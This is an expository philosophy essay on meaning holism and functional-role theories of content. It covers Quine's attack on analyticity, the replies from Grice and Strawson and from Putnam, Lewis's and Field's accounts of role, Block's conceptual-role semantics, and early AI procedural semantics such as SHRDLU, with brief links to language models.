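# Meaning holism, functionalism about mental content, and representation in artificial systems

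## Mental content, functional role and Quine's attack on analyticity

Mental content is what a thought, belief or other internal state is about and what it represents as being so. When someone believes that it is raining, a theory of content tries to explain why their brain state is about the weather rather than something else. The same question arises for machines. A robot that steers around a chair has something in its memory that its designers describe as the chair's position, and we can ask what makes that description correct, other than the designers' habit of using it.

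Functionalism is the widely held view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states. For a functionalist about content, a state is about rain because rain tends to cause it, and because it leads people to look for umbrellas and to have further thoughts, such as that the washing is getting wet. Meaning holism is the view that the contents of all of a system's symbols depend on one another, so that a change in one changes the rest. From the 1980s onward, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that functionalism about content fails because it leads to holism. He took an essential step of the argument from a 1951 article in which the logician W. V. Quine denied that there is any principled line between truths that rest on meaning and truths that rest on fact.

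### Vehicle, content and attitude

The belief that there is a squirrel in the garden has a vehicle, a content and an attitude. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the belief, presumably a pattern of neural activity in a person and a stored string or list of numbers in a computer. The content is that there is a squirrel in the garden. The attitude is the way someone holds that content. People can hold the same content with different attitudes, as when a child hopes that there is a squirrel in the garden and the owner of the bird table fears it. Different vehicles can also share a content, as an English sentence and its French translation do. A machine's vehicles are easy to inspect, but an engineer can print one out in full and still not know what, if anything, it is about.

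Functionalism can be a theory of attitudes or a theory of content. Believing that one will win the lottery plausibly differs from wanting to win it in what the two states do. As Block (1998) points out in *Holism*, only the belief leads someone to test-drive a Ferrari. Functionalism about attitudes explains the difference between belief and desire in this way. Functionalism about content makes the bolder claim that roles also explain what the two states have in common, namely the content that one will win. The relevant roles are the ways states with this content interact with perception, with action and with each other. A philosopher can accept functionalism about attitudes and reject functionalism about content, as Fodor did.

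A state's functional role is the whole set of its causal relations, many of which have nothing to do with meaning. In Block's example, a depressing thought might lower someone's immunity and make her ill, but nobody would count the illness as part of what the thought means. Theorists who explain content by roles therefore usually consider only a thought's inferential role, which is its part in reasoning. This consists of what the thinker would accept as grounds for the thought and what she would conclude from it. The view that inferential role fixes content is called inferential-role semantics, or conceptual-role semantics.

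### Atomism, molecularism and holism

How many of its connections to other words does the word "squirrel" need in order to mean what it does? The same question applies to whatever symbol plays the same role in someone's thinking.

Atomists hold that a symbol can have its content whatever other symbols the system has, usually because of some causal connection between the symbol and things in the world. A creature with no word for trees or tails could have a word for squirrels, provided that squirrels affected it in the right way. Molecularists think that the meaning of "squirrel" depends on a limited set of other words. It might depend on "animal" but not on "peanut", so a person who had never seen a squirrel eat would still mean the same thing by "squirrel" as everyone else.

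For a holist, the dependence of one word's meaning on others has no stopping point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) traces a chain from "squirrel" to "animal", from "animal" to "koala" and from "koala" to "Australia". Words can also be linked more directly, since anyone who knows what a squirrel is will infer that it is not a building. If all of these inferences help to fix the meaning of "squirrel", then a person who changes what she means by "Australia" also changes what she means by "squirrel", and it is hard to see how two people with different opinions could ever mean the same thing by any word.

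The molecularist takes what looks like a sensible middle position, but has to explain why the inference from "squirrel" to "animal" helps to fix the meaning of "squirrel" when the inference from "squirrel" to "fond of nuts" does not. The natural explanation is that "squirrels are animals" is analytic, or true by meaning alone, whereas "squirrels are fond of nuts" is synthetic, or true because of how the world is. So the molecularist seems to need the distinction that Quine attacked.

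The machines in this debate are mostly language models, which Millière and Buckner (2026) survey in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A language model is a neural network, a layered arrangement of simple computing units with adjustable numerical weights on their connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well. Developers then usually train the model further, on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, so that it follows instructions. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}) of each possible next one, so after "To be or not to" it might give "be" the highest probability. Each token starts as a generic list of numbers, and every layer revises the list by mixing in information from other tokens in the passage. In "The student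 chose the class because it was easy", this mixing lets the network link "it" to "class". The list that a layer produces for a given input is an activation vector. Activation vectors are the obvious candidates for vehicles of content in such a system. The question about "squirrel" arises again for these vectors, namely whether they have any content and whether that content depends on connections to the world, to a few other vectors or to all of them.

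### Quine's circle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* gives "If Holmes killed Sikes, then Sikes is dead" as an example of an apparently analytic sentence. Anyone who knows the words finds it hard to doubt, but can easily doubt that Holmes killed Sikes. The difference mattered a great deal in 1951, because many philosophers since Gottlob Frege had hoped to show that logic, mathematics and much of philosophy are analytic. Mueller explains in *Putnam versus Quine on Revisability and the Analytic–Synthetic Distinction* that Rudolf Carnap and other logical empiricists used this idea to account for the necessity of mathematics while still holding that knowledge of the world comes from experience. On their view, such truths hold because people have settled on a language in which they hold.

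Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, asked what "analytic" means. Immanuel Kant had described an analytic statement as one whose subject already contains its predicate, but containment is a metaphor here, and the description covers only statements of subject-predicate form. Others had described it as a statement whose denial is self-contradictory, but "self-contradictory" in the broad sense required is no clearer than "analytic". The remaining description, "true by virtue of meanings and independently of fact", depends on an account of meaning. The meaning of an expression is not the thing it names, since "the Evening Star" and "the Morning Star" differ in meaning but name one planet, as astronomers had to discover. Nor is the meaning of a general term the collection of things it applies to, since "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" differ in meaning but perhaps apply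 to the same animals. Quine proposed to stop looking for objects called meanings and to ask only when two expressions are synonymous and when a sentence is analytic.

He then divides the supposedly analytic sentences into two classes. The first contains logical truths such as "No unmarried man is married", which stays true however one reinterprets "man" and "married", so long as "no", "un-" and the other logical words keep their sense. Quine raises no difficulty about these here. The second contains sentences such as "No bachelor is married", which becomes a logical truth only when someone replaces "bachelor" with "unmarried man". That replacement is justified because the two are synonyms, so explaining why these sentences are analytic requires explaining synonymy.

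Quine argues that definitions usually presuppose synonymy and so cannot be its source. A lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting that speakers already use the two alike. Explication, Carnap's term for a definition that improves on a vague word, also relies on earlier synonymies, because the new definition has to match the old usage wherever the old usage was clear. Quine makes an exception for new signs introduced purely as abbreviations, which do become synonyms by definition, though few English words began that way.

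Another proposal, from Leibniz, is that two expressions are synonymous if swapping them in any sentence never turns a truth into a falsehood. Quine sets aside exceptions such as "bachelor of arts" and sentences about how many letters a word has. The more serious problem is that the result of the test depends on the language. In a language with only predicates and elementary logic, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass the test if they apply to the same creatures, even though they differ in meaning. The test is therefore too weak, but adding the word "necessarily" to the language strengthens it. "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are bachelors" is true, so if the swap preserves truth, "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are unmarried men" is true as well. The heart and kidney descriptions now fail. But "necessarily" sorts the cases correctly only if it is understood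 to produce a truth exactly when applied to an analytic sentence, and analyticity is what the test was supposed to help explain. Quine says this argument is not flatly circular but resembles "a closed curve in space".

Carnap suggested that the difficulty of explaining analyticity comes from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that explicit semantical rules would remove it in an artificial language. If the rules for a language L₀ list its analytic sentences, a reader learns which sentences are on the list but not what it is for a sentence to be analytic, and the author could have drawn up a different list. If the rules instead list certain sentences as true, "analytic" can be defined as "true according to the semantical rules". But not every list of truths is a set of semantical rules, and only its heading distinguishes this list from the others. Similarly, a programmer can label some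 of a computer program's stored sentences "definitions" and the rest "facts", but the labels have no effect unless the program treats the two groups differently.

So each attempt to explain one member of the family (analytic, synonymous, necessary, semantical rule) draws on another member. This circularity is only part of Quine's argument, though many readers have taken it to be the whole, and the rest is about evidence. Hilary Putnam, a Harvard colleague of Quine's who had criticised the article in 1962, calls the common reading much too simple in *'Two dogmas' revisited* (Putnam 1976). The circularity argument would also be weak by itself, since many respectable notions are explained in terms of one another.

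### Evidence and meaning

The verification theory of meaning, popular among empiricists at the time, offered a way out of the circle. It holds that a statement's meaning is the method of confirming or disconfirming it by experience. Two statements are then synonymous if the same experiences would count for and against both, and an analytic statement is the limiting case that every experience confirms. Quine concedes that the theory, if correct, rescues analyticity. But he replies that single statements have no confirming experiences of their own. Statements meet experience "not individually but only as a corporate body".

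The reasoning behind this goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. A hypothesis H almost never implies an observation O without auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. If O fails to occur, it follows only that H and A₁ to Aₙ are not all true. Suppose a householder thinks there are squirrels in the attic and leaves a camera there for a day, but it records nothing. She can give up her hypothesis, or she can keep it and decide that the battery was flat, that squirrels are too light to trip the sensor, or that the squirrels were out. The empty memory card is consistent with each of these explanations.

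Quine extends this to everything anyone believes. He pictures the whole of science as a field that touches experience only at its edges. Statements such as "there are brick houses on Elm Street" are near the edge, and people would readily drop this one if they walked down the street and saw none there. Physics, mathematics and logic are closer to the middle. A conflict with experience at the edge forces changes somewhere in the field, but there is much latitude about where, so a person can keep any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere. Equally, "no statement is immune to revision". For example, some had proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false, to simplify quantum mechanics. Statements that look analytic are just the ones people are most reluctant to revise, and that reluctance is a matter of degree.

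This goes further than Duhem's point. Mueller notes that the logic of testing shows only that observation and logic alone do not settle which statement to revise, and that every statement used in the prediction is a candidate. It does not follow that the choice is free. More evidence may settle it (the householder can check the battery), and a person may have good empirical reasons for leaving some candidates alone. Quine later withdrew the claim that experience tests science only as a whole.

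Even if Quine is right about all of this, he has so far established only evidence holism, the claim that whether an observation supports a statement depends on what else one accepts. An atomist about meaning can agree. She can say that the evidence for squirrels in the attic depends on beliefs about batteries and sensors, but that "squirrel" means what it does because of a causal connection with squirrels, which flat batteries do not affect.

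Holism about evidence implies holism about meaning only with a further premise about what meaning is, such as the verification theory. As Block explains, if a sentence's meaning is whatever would confirm it, and what would confirm it depends on a whole theory, then its meaning depends on the whole theory. "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" is usually credited with meaning holism, but it reaches that view, if at all, through a theory of meaning that Quine presents as someone else's. Still, Quine does write that the unit of "empirical significance" is the whole of science, which sounds like the verification theory with a larger unit, and Carl Hempel had said something close to it about statements and their logical relations a year earlier. Anyone who rejects the verification theory can accept everything Quine says about testing and remain an atomist about meaning. Functionalists about content cannot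 do this as easily, because they hold that role fixes content, and a statement's relations to evidence are part of its role.

The meaning of "squirrel" could depend on everything a person believes without changing whenever a belief changes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on holism points out. The result of an election depends on every vote, yet a single voter could usually have voted the other way without changing the winner. In the same way, many different bodies of belief might give "squirrel" the same meaning. The troublesome kind of holism, on which people with different beliefs never share a meaning, needs the further assumption that every difference in what determines meaning changes the meaning. Evidence holism does not support that assumption, and "Two Dogmas" contains no argument for it.

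### Grice and Strawson's defence

Grice and Strawson (1956) gave the best-known early reply in *In Defense of a Dogma*. They observe that Quine denies that the distinction exists, which is a stronger claim than that it is vague or useless. Yet people who use the words "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree on where to apply them, even in new cases. If a pair of terms has a steady use over an open-ended range of cases, the cases must differ somehow. Ordinary speakers also say that "bachelor" means the same as "unmarried man" and that "creature with a heart" does not mean the same as "creature with a kidney". If this contrast is empty, so is talk of correct translation. It is then hard to maintain that sentences mean anything, because if we can ask what a sentence means, we can call two sentences synonymous when the same answers are true of both.

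Agreement in use shows that speakers are responding to something, but not that they are responding to a difference between meaning and fact. Grice and Strawson anticipate a version of this worry, that philosophers who share a mistaken theory might agree on which sentences seem to have a property that no sentence has. They answer that Quine would then need to argue for so unflattering a diagnosis. Pigden objects in *Two Dogmatists* that the agreement doesn't require a shared illusion. If "analytic" covers several different sorts of sentence that people have learned to list together, they can agree on the list even though the sorts have no common nature. That seems right, and it matters for content because a molecularist needs the sentences on the list to share a role in fixing what the words mean.

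Grice and Strawson's stronger reply is that Quine demands too much of an explanation. He wants a strict definition of "analytic" that uses no related term, and they argue that hardly any expression could be defined that way. Nobody can define "morally wrong" without using "blameworthy" or a related term, or "true" without "false", "fact" and "statement", and few conclude that these words lack sense. One can explain such notions less formally. Suppose a man claims that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of mathematical logic. His hearers don't believe him, but they know what would change their minds: the child could expound the theory and answer questions on it. Suppose another man claims that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally and that nothing about the child is freakish. His hearers don't understand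 what he is claiming, and no child he could show them would prove him right. The difference between disbelief and incomprehension thus explains one kind of impossibility without using Quine's circle of related terms.

The example is good, but less decisive than it appears. Quine later pointed out that people would react in much the same way to a denial of "There have been black dogs" as to a denial of "No bachelor is married". If someone seriously and literally denied that any dog had ever been black, hearers would also wonder what he meant by "dog" or "black", yet hardly anyone would call the existence of black dogs a truth of meaning. The hearers' incomprehension may just be very strong disbelief at the denial of something very obvious.

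Grice and Strawson can accept Quine's premise that people may one day reject any sentence they now accept. But people can reject a sentence either because they discover that what it expressed is false or because it has come to express something else. If "bachelors are unmarried" became false because "bachelor" had come to mean anyone who lives alone, nobody would have learned anything about bachelors. Universal revisability is therefore compatible with analyticity as long as one can tell a change of opinion from a change of meaning. Quine's side will answer that this assumes the notion of sameness of meaning, which was in dispute. They are right, but the argument still shows that revisability by itself does not refute analyticity.

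Grice and Strawson respond similarly to evidence holism. If an experience supports a statement only given certain assumptions, they can build those assumptions into the account of synonymy: two statements are synonymous if, on any given assumptions about the truth of other statements, the same experiences support both to the same degree. Although they do not draw this out, a statement's meaning would then be a kind of table that pairs each set of assumptions with the experiences that would count for or against the statement. The table need not change when a person changes her mind about which assumptions are true, so even a verificationist could accept that evidence is holistic and deny that each new belief brings new meanings. But if the assumptions can include "some bachelors are married", the same experiences may support "Tom is a bachelor" and "Tom is an unmarried man" to different degrees,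 and the definition fails for the stock example of synonymy. To exclude that assumption, one would have to say that it conflicts with the meaning of "bachelor". Grice and Strawson say that they do not wish to defend the definition, only to show that Quine has not ruled one out, and it may be enough for that limited purpose.

Towards the end of "In Defense of a Dogma", Grice and Strawson concede that there may be statements, particularly in science, about which it is pointless to ask whether a revision changed the concept or only the belief. They cannot cite any, but add that this may be due to their ignorance of the sciences.

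### Putnam on "bachelor" and "kinetic energy"

Putnam's example was kinetic energy, which in Newtonian mechanics is ½mv² for a body with mass m and speed v. Before 1905, this statement had as good a claim as any sentence of physics to be a definition. Special relativity replaced the formula with mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1), where c is the speed of light. At low speeds this equals ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² plus still smaller terms, so for an airliner the two formulas differ by less than one part in a trillion. For an electron at half the speed of light, the old formula gives a figure about a fifth too low.

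Putnam's "The Analytic and the Synthetic" (1962) argues that when physicists gave up the formula ½mv² for kinetic energy after 1905, they discovered that they had been wrong about kinetic energy. Putnam sees no reason to say that the formula had been true by definition and that "kinetic energy" then came to express a new concept. He calls "kinetic energy" a law-cluster term because its identity came from the many laws in which it occurred, including the conservation of energy, rather than from a single formula. Physicists could therefore give up any one of these laws and still be talking about the same quantity.

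"Bachelor", by contrast, has a single exceptionless test, being an unmarried man, and there is no body of laws about bachelors that could come into conflict with it. Speakers can therefore hold "all bachelors are unmarried" fixed for good without obstructing any inquiry. Putnam concludes that the sentence is analytic. Shapiro (2018), in *Changing the subject*, summarizes Putnam's position as being that Quine is wrong to deny the analytic-synthetic distinction but right that analyticity plays no significant role in philosophy or science, except perhaps in linguistics.

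Few words seem to be like "bachelor", which matters for a theory of content. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, says that some general names admit of an explicit definition straight off and that "the overwhelming majority do not". "Squirrel" surely belongs with the majority. People recognise squirrels by tail, teeth, habits and ancestry, and zoologists could correct any item on that list and still be talking about squirrels. A molecularist who relies on Putnam's concession can therefore give a meaning for "bachelor", and perhaps for "vixen", but not for "squirrel", "water" or "energy".

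On Mueller's reading, Putnam replaces the analytic-synthetic distinction with a looser one, in which a statement's standing depends on the inquiry under way. A principle that scientists take for granted while testing one hypothesis can, in another setting, be a factual assumption that needs support. This is a helpful account of scientific method, but a molecularist can't use it to identify which inferences fix the content of "squirrel", because on this account a principle's standing changes from one inquiry to the next while the meanings of its words stay the same.

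### Four arguments in Quine's case

When Fodor and Ernest Lepore later used Quine against conceptual-role semantics, Georges Rey replied that Quine's case conflates four arguments of different merit. The first is an attack on truth by convention, the idea that people make certain sentences true by agreeing to treat them as true. Quine had already argued in 1936 that because there are infinitely many logical truths, the conventions would have to be general, and that applying a general convention to a particular case requires logic. The second argument appeals to revisability, and the third to confirmation holism, the usual name for evidence holism. The fourth is that calling a sentence analytic explains nothing that its being obvious and deeply entrenched would not explain equally well.

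A critic of functional-role theories does not need most of Quine's attack on analyticity. The attack on truth by convention is irrelevant, because a theorist can say that the inference from "squirrel" to "animal" helps fix the content of "squirrel" without saying that agreement makes squirrels animals. The claim that any belief can be revised would help the critic only if a thinker could give up the inference and keep the content, which is what the two sides dispute. Confirmation holism concerns evidential support, so to use it against a theory of content the critic must borrow the functional-role theorist's premise that role fixes content. Even with that premise, the critic can conclude only that a thought's evidential connections extend throughout a thinker's beliefs, not that all of them fix its content.

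The critic of molecularism needs the charge of vacuity. Molecularists propose that only some of the inferences a thinker makes with "squirrel" fix its content. The critic replies that these inferences differ from the others only in that the thinker is surer of them or makes them more quickly, and that people can also be very sure and very quick about plain matters of fact, such as the existence of black dogs. If that is correct, the molecularist's distinction is arbitrary. Revisability and confirmation holism still provide some supporting evidence, since they help explain why a sentence of fact might come to feel like a truth of meaning.

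But Quine's charge that analyticity is an empty notion depends on how thoroughly he searched for a basis for it. He looked at dictionaries, at the substitution of words within sentences and at the rules of formal languages. Rey thinks the four arguments really count against an assumption that defenders of analyticity had made without noticing, that anyone can draw the distinction by reflecting on what he means. He thinks there is abundant reason to reject that assumption anyway. Without it, some of the connections among a thinker's states might constitute their content even though neither the thinker nor his conversation partners can tell which ones do. To rule this out, a critic has to show that no difference in how the states work would distinguish those connections from the others.

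## Functional-role theories in philosophy and early artificial intelligence, 1960–1986

Philosophers first used functional roles to explain what makes a state a pain or a belief, and later to explain what a belief is about. Putnam set the pattern in 1960, when he compared a person's mental states with the states of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that follows a fixed table of instructions. Block (2007) recounts in *What Is Functionalism?* that Putnam at first denied that mental states are states of this kind, but had come close to saying they are by 1967. Over the next two decades, other philosophers extended the idea to the contents of thoughts. Programmers developed a similar idea while trying to get computers to answer questions in English.

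### Putnam's machine states

A machine table has an entry for each combination of a state and an input, and the entry gives the output and the next state. Putnam replaced the machine's inputs with signals from the senses and its outputs with signals to the muscles, and he let the table contain probabilities instead of certainties. He hypothesised that to be in pain is to be in a particular state of such a table. A person and an octopus could then both be in pain even though their nervous systems have little in common. The hypothesis also avoids a difficulty for behaviourism, the view that mental states are dispositions to behave. Someone who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if she recognises it as an ice cream, so the desire alone does not determine her behaviour. A machine table can allow for this because its entries connect each state with other states as well as with behaviour.

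Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates the idea with a machine that sells drinks for ten cents and accepts nickels and dimes.

| Input | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | No output; go to state 2 | Drink; go to state 1 |
| Dime (10 cents) | Drink; stay in state 1 | Drink and a nickel; go to state 1 |

In state 1 the machine needs ten cents for the next drink, and in state 2 it needs five. Block suggests thinking of the states as "dime-desire" and "nickel-desire", though he adds that no functionalist would say that a drinks machine has desires. The table does not specify what the states are made of. State 2 might be the position of a lever in one machine and the charge on a capacitor in another.

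### Lewis's definitions

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, shows how to define state 1 and state 2 together, without already understanding either, even though the entries for each mention the other. He imagines a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners learn what these unfamiliar names mean from the story, because the detective has reserved them for whichever three people did these things. He could have begun with "There are three people such that" and told the same story with variables in place of the names. Logicians call the rewritten version of a theory its Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum.

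Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of the same sort. It consists of platitudes that everyone knows about how stimuli cause mental states and how these states cause behaviour and other mental states. Words such as "pain" and "desire" take the place of the detective's X, Y and Z.

To apply the method to the drinks machine, let T(P, Q) stand for the claim that four conditions hold of the states P and Q:

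1. A nickel in P produces nothing and leads to Q.
2. A dime in P produces a drink and leaves the machine in P.
3. A nickel in Q produces a drink and leads to P.
4. A dime in Q produces a drink and a nickel and leads to P.

The definitions are then:

x is in state 1 if and only if ∃P∃Q [T(P, Q) and x is in P]

x is in state 2 if and only if ∃P∃Q [T(P, Q) and x is in Q]

In words, a machine is in state 1 if it has two states that satisfy all four conditions and it is in the P-state of the pair. The names "state 1" and "state 2" no longer appear on the right-hand side, which mentions only coins, drinks and logical relations. The definitions are therefore no longer circular, but each one now contains the entire table.

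Putnam and Lewis disagree about what pain is. Lewis identifies pain with whatever state occupies the role, so if a neural state occupies that role in people, pain in people is that neural state. Putnam identifies pain with the more abstract state of having some state that plays the role. On both views, what makes a state pain depends on its relations to all the other states in the theory.

### One changed cell

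Suppose the owner alters a drinks machine so that it keeps the change. A dime in state 2 now produces a drink but no nickel, and everything else stays the same. The original definition of state 1 requires a pair of states that satisfies all four conditions, and the fourth requires the machine to give out a nickel. The altered machine never does, so it has no such pair, and neither of its states is state 1 or state 2 of the original machine.

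This result is odd for state 1, since conditions 1 and 2 still hold and a customer who always pays with a dime would never notice the alteration. The result is the same even if nobody ever puts in a dime after a nickel. *What is functionalism?* (Block, 1996) explains that a machine realizes a table only if it would also have responded correctly to the inputs it did not receive.

In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) argue against machine functionalism, the view that psychological states are machine-table states. If one person who stubs a toe will most probably say "damn" and another "darn", the view implies that they have different types of pain. The difference also spreads, because two states count as different if they lead to different states. Any state that leads to the pain therefore differs between the two people, and so does any state that leads to that one.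 Block and Fodor conclude that if every state can eventually lead to every other, two automata share either all their states or none.

The condition that every state leads to every other matters in some cases. If both drinks machines also had a permanent sold-out state in which they returned every coin, they would share this state by Block and Fodor's test, because everything that follows it is the same in both. By Lewis's method they would not share even this state, because its definition would include condition 4 along with the rest of the table.

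An obvious reply is to describe the machines less finely. If condition 4 required only "a drink, with or without change", both machines would satisfy it and share both states. Block and Fodor accept that their argument doesn't rule out that psychological states might correspond to some more abstract property of machine tables, but they point out that this claim is much weaker than Putnam's. A description can also be too coarse. They credit Putnam with observing that if nothing counts as a change of state, everything realizes a machine that has one state and stays in it.

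Lewis can resist the objection in two other ways. His theory of pain includes only common knowledge about people in general, which may include the fact that people exclaim when they stub a toe but not that one person prefers to say "darn". He also allows a theory to contain small mistakes. If the detective gets the time of Y's visit to the attic wrong, his names still refer to the three people of whom the story is most nearly true, provided that it is close enough to true and no other three fit it equally well. The altered drinks machine satisfies three of the four conditions if its states keep their original order and none if they are swapped, so by this standard it probably does have states 1 and 2. Lewis admits, however, that nearness to truth is hard to analyse.

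These replies are convincing for drinks machines because it is fairly clear which differences to ignore. The differences between the two machines matter to an accountant checking the takings, but not to someone who wants a drink. For beliefs about squirrels, it is much less clear which differences to ignore, and a theorist faces the molecularist's problem of saying which opinions affect what people mean by "squirrel". Block says that functionalists need a molecularist way of identifying states. He adds that even a successful account of what all pains share might not carry over to beliefs and meanings, an account of which may need the analytic-synthetic distinction.

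### From states to symbols

A machine table is also unsuited to a theory of belief because it is a finite list of separate states. A person who can believe that 1 + 1 = 2 and that 2 + 2 = 4 could, given enough memory, believe infinitely many such things. A list also does not show how the belief that P is related to the belief that P and Q. Block and Fodor compare beliefs to sentences, which people build from a fixed vocabulary by applying the same rules repeatedly.

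Fodor took up the comparison in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Rey's *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* describes Fodor's theory that to believe something is to stand in a certain computational relation to a sentence encoded in the brain. This accounts for the structure of beliefs but leaves open what gives the parts of the inner sentences their contents. Inferential role was an obvious candidate. Dennett (1991) notes in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* that Fodor's 1968 book *Psychological Explanation* never tied a state's content to its function, though some passages seemed to permit it.

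Wilfrid Sellars had already proposed a role theory for words in the 1950s. On his view, someone who explains that "cheval" means horse is saying that "cheval" has the same role in French as "horse" has in English, rather than relating a French word to an animal. A word's role includes inferences from one sentence to another. It also includes moves from perception into language, as when speakers see a horse and say so, and from language into action, as when someone says "I shall now open the gate" and opens it. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, classifies this as a theory of meaning as translation. The theory has to allow for some mismatch between the roles, because some French cooks have recipes for horse and most English cooks do not.

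Gilbert Harman applied the idea to thoughts in the 1970s and 1980s. He held that words get their meanings from the thoughts people use them to express, that thoughts get their contents from the concepts that make them up, and that a concept gets its content from its role in the thinker's psychology. For example, a person has the concept of conjunction if she is disposed to infer "P and Q" from P together with Q, and to infer each of them from "P and Q". The role of a concept such as red must also include perception, since someone could know many truths about red and be unable to recognise it. Harman thought that roles extend into the thinker's normal surroundings, so two people who are internally alike could have thoughts with different contents. Other theorists define the role only up to the surface of the body and leave the relation to the surroundings to a separate theory.

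### Field's formula

Hartry Field defined conceptual role in terms of probability in "Logic, Meaning, and Conceptual Role" (1977). P(A | B) is the probability that a given thinker would assign to thought A on the supposition that thought B is true. The role of A for her is the function that takes each thought B to P(A | B). Thoughts A and B have the same role for her if P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every thought C.

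Suppose a householder suspects that there are squirrels in her attic. She might give this thought a probability of 0.1 on the supposition that her camera recorded nothing, and 0.4 on the supposition that it recorded nothing and something is scratching above the ceiling. She would also have a number for every other thought she can entertain. Roles of this kind distinguish thoughts about the same thing. Someone who does not know that the Morning Star is the Evening Star will give different probabilities to "the Morning Star still exists" and "the Evening Star still exists" on the supposition that the Evening Star has exploded.

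For logical words, the formula works well. Setting aside suppositions that are contradictory, any thinker with coherent probabilities will satisfy

P(not-A | C) = 1 − P(A | C)

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | A and C)

whatever else she believes. These equations describe something that all such thinkers have in common, which might serve as the role of "not" or "and". But no similar equation holds for "squirrel", because coherence does not settle how likely squirrels are given scratching noises.

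Whether a thought keeps its role when its thinker learns something depends on which probabilities the formula uses. Suppose the householder hears the scratching and becomes certain of N. Her new probability for A given E is her old probability for A given E and N, so it rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If her current probabilities fix the role, hearing the noise has changed the content of her thought. A theorist could avoid this by using the probabilities she had before she learned anything. These already contain a number for every combination of evidence, much as Grice and Strawson's definition of synonymy pairs sets of assumptions with experiences. But a neighbour who trusted cameras more would have begun with different numbers, and under this definition of role, a difference in one number is enough to make the roles different.

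Field offered the definition for comparing thoughts within one person, not between people, so he was not claiming that the neighbours mean different things. He also added an account of reference to his account of role. The definition gives no standard for when two people's roles are the same or close enough and, as Fodor and Lepore later objected, no rule for combining the roles of words into the role of a phrase.

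### Block's requirements

Field's formula relates thoughts only to other thoughts. Block's "Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology" (1986) proposes a broader kind of role. He begins with what a theory of meaning ought to explain, including what makes a symbol meaningful at all, how a sentence's meaning depends on its parts, and how an expression's meaning is connected with learning and using it. He then argues that conceptual-role semantics has the best prospects of explaining them.

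Block says conceptual role covers only some of a symbol's effects, just as the culinary role of herring leaves out most of their effects, such as those on the creatures they eat. Conceptual role includes the symbol's part in deductive and inductive inference and in decision-making, as well as how perception leads to the symbol and how the symbol leads to action. A set of symbols connected only with one another would therefore not meet Block's requirements. This is one reason philosophers have since used language models to test his theory.

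Learning physics in a classroom is an example of how this could work. A student meets "force", "mass", "energy" and "momentum" at about the same time, and nobody defines them all in words she already knows. She learns how the terms relate to one another and to some older terms, and how to use them to solve problems, and by the end she understands them. This is close to how the detective's audience learns "X", "Y" and "Z", except that the student learns not just a story but also how to use the words.

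Block also uses roles to explain why meaning does not need an endless series of interpreters. An English sentence can inherit its meaning from the thoughts of the people who use it, but the symbols in which they think must get their meaning some other way, because nobody reads them. If a symbol has meaning because of what it does in the thinker, it needs no reader. Block treats this internal role as only one part of meaning, with reference as the second. He does not say which inferences belong to a symbol's role and which are mere opinion.

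### Meanings as procedures

By then, artificial intelligence researchers had been building small systems of roles for almost twenty years. In the late 1960s William Woods designed a program that answered questions about airline flights. It treated the meaning of a question as a procedure for finding the answer, so a question about flights from Boston to Chicago became an instruction to go through the listed flights and check where each one began and ended. Woods and others called this approach procedural semantics. He later used it in a system that answered geologists' questions about moon rocks.

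Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which he developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970, took instructions in English about coloured blocks. The blocks and the arm that moved them existed only as data and as a picture on a screen. When a user typed "Pick up a big red block", the program first grouped the words into a verb, "pick up", and a noun phrase, "a big red block". It turned the noun phrase into a small search program, which looked through the stored facts for an item listed as a block, as red and as big. Because the phrase began with "a", any such item would do. ("Grasp the pyramid" got a request for clarification, since there were several pyramids.)

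The search found a suitable block, and the program set the goal of picking it up. The routine for picking something up required a clear top, but this block had a green one on it, so the program called another routine, which found an empty space and moved the green block there. The program then moved the simulated hand to the red block, grasped and raised it, updated its stored facts and printed "OK".

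According to procedural semantics, the meaning of "pick up" for SHRDLU is the routine that the phrase calls, and the meaning of "red" is a test on the stored facts. The routines depend on one another, as the states of the drinks machine do. The routine for picking things up calls the one for clearing a block, which calls one for finding space, so a programmer who changed how SHRDLU looks for space would also change what it does when told to pick something up. It would seem strange to say that this gives "pick up" a new meaning, but procedural semantics has no obvious way to avoid that conclusion unless it can separate the essential parts of a routine from the rest.

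The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird proposed in 1977 that people understand sentences in a similar way. A compiler translates a programmer's instructions into machine code, which the computer can then run. Johnson-Laird suggested that a listener likewise translates a sentence into a mental program and then decides whether to run it. This explains how someone can understand an order and refuse to obey it, or understand a question and choose not to work out the answer.

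### Fodor on compiling

Fodor argued in reply, in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978), that compiling a sentence only translates it into another language. A person who asks what "Pick up a big red block" means and receives a French translation will learn the answer only if she understands French. Machine code is also a set of symbols, so if we need to explain how English words relate to blocks, we need to explain how the code does too. The most natural interpretation of the code is that it concerns the machine's memory, such as which number to copy from which address. A compiled sentence would then seem to be about addresses instead of blocks.

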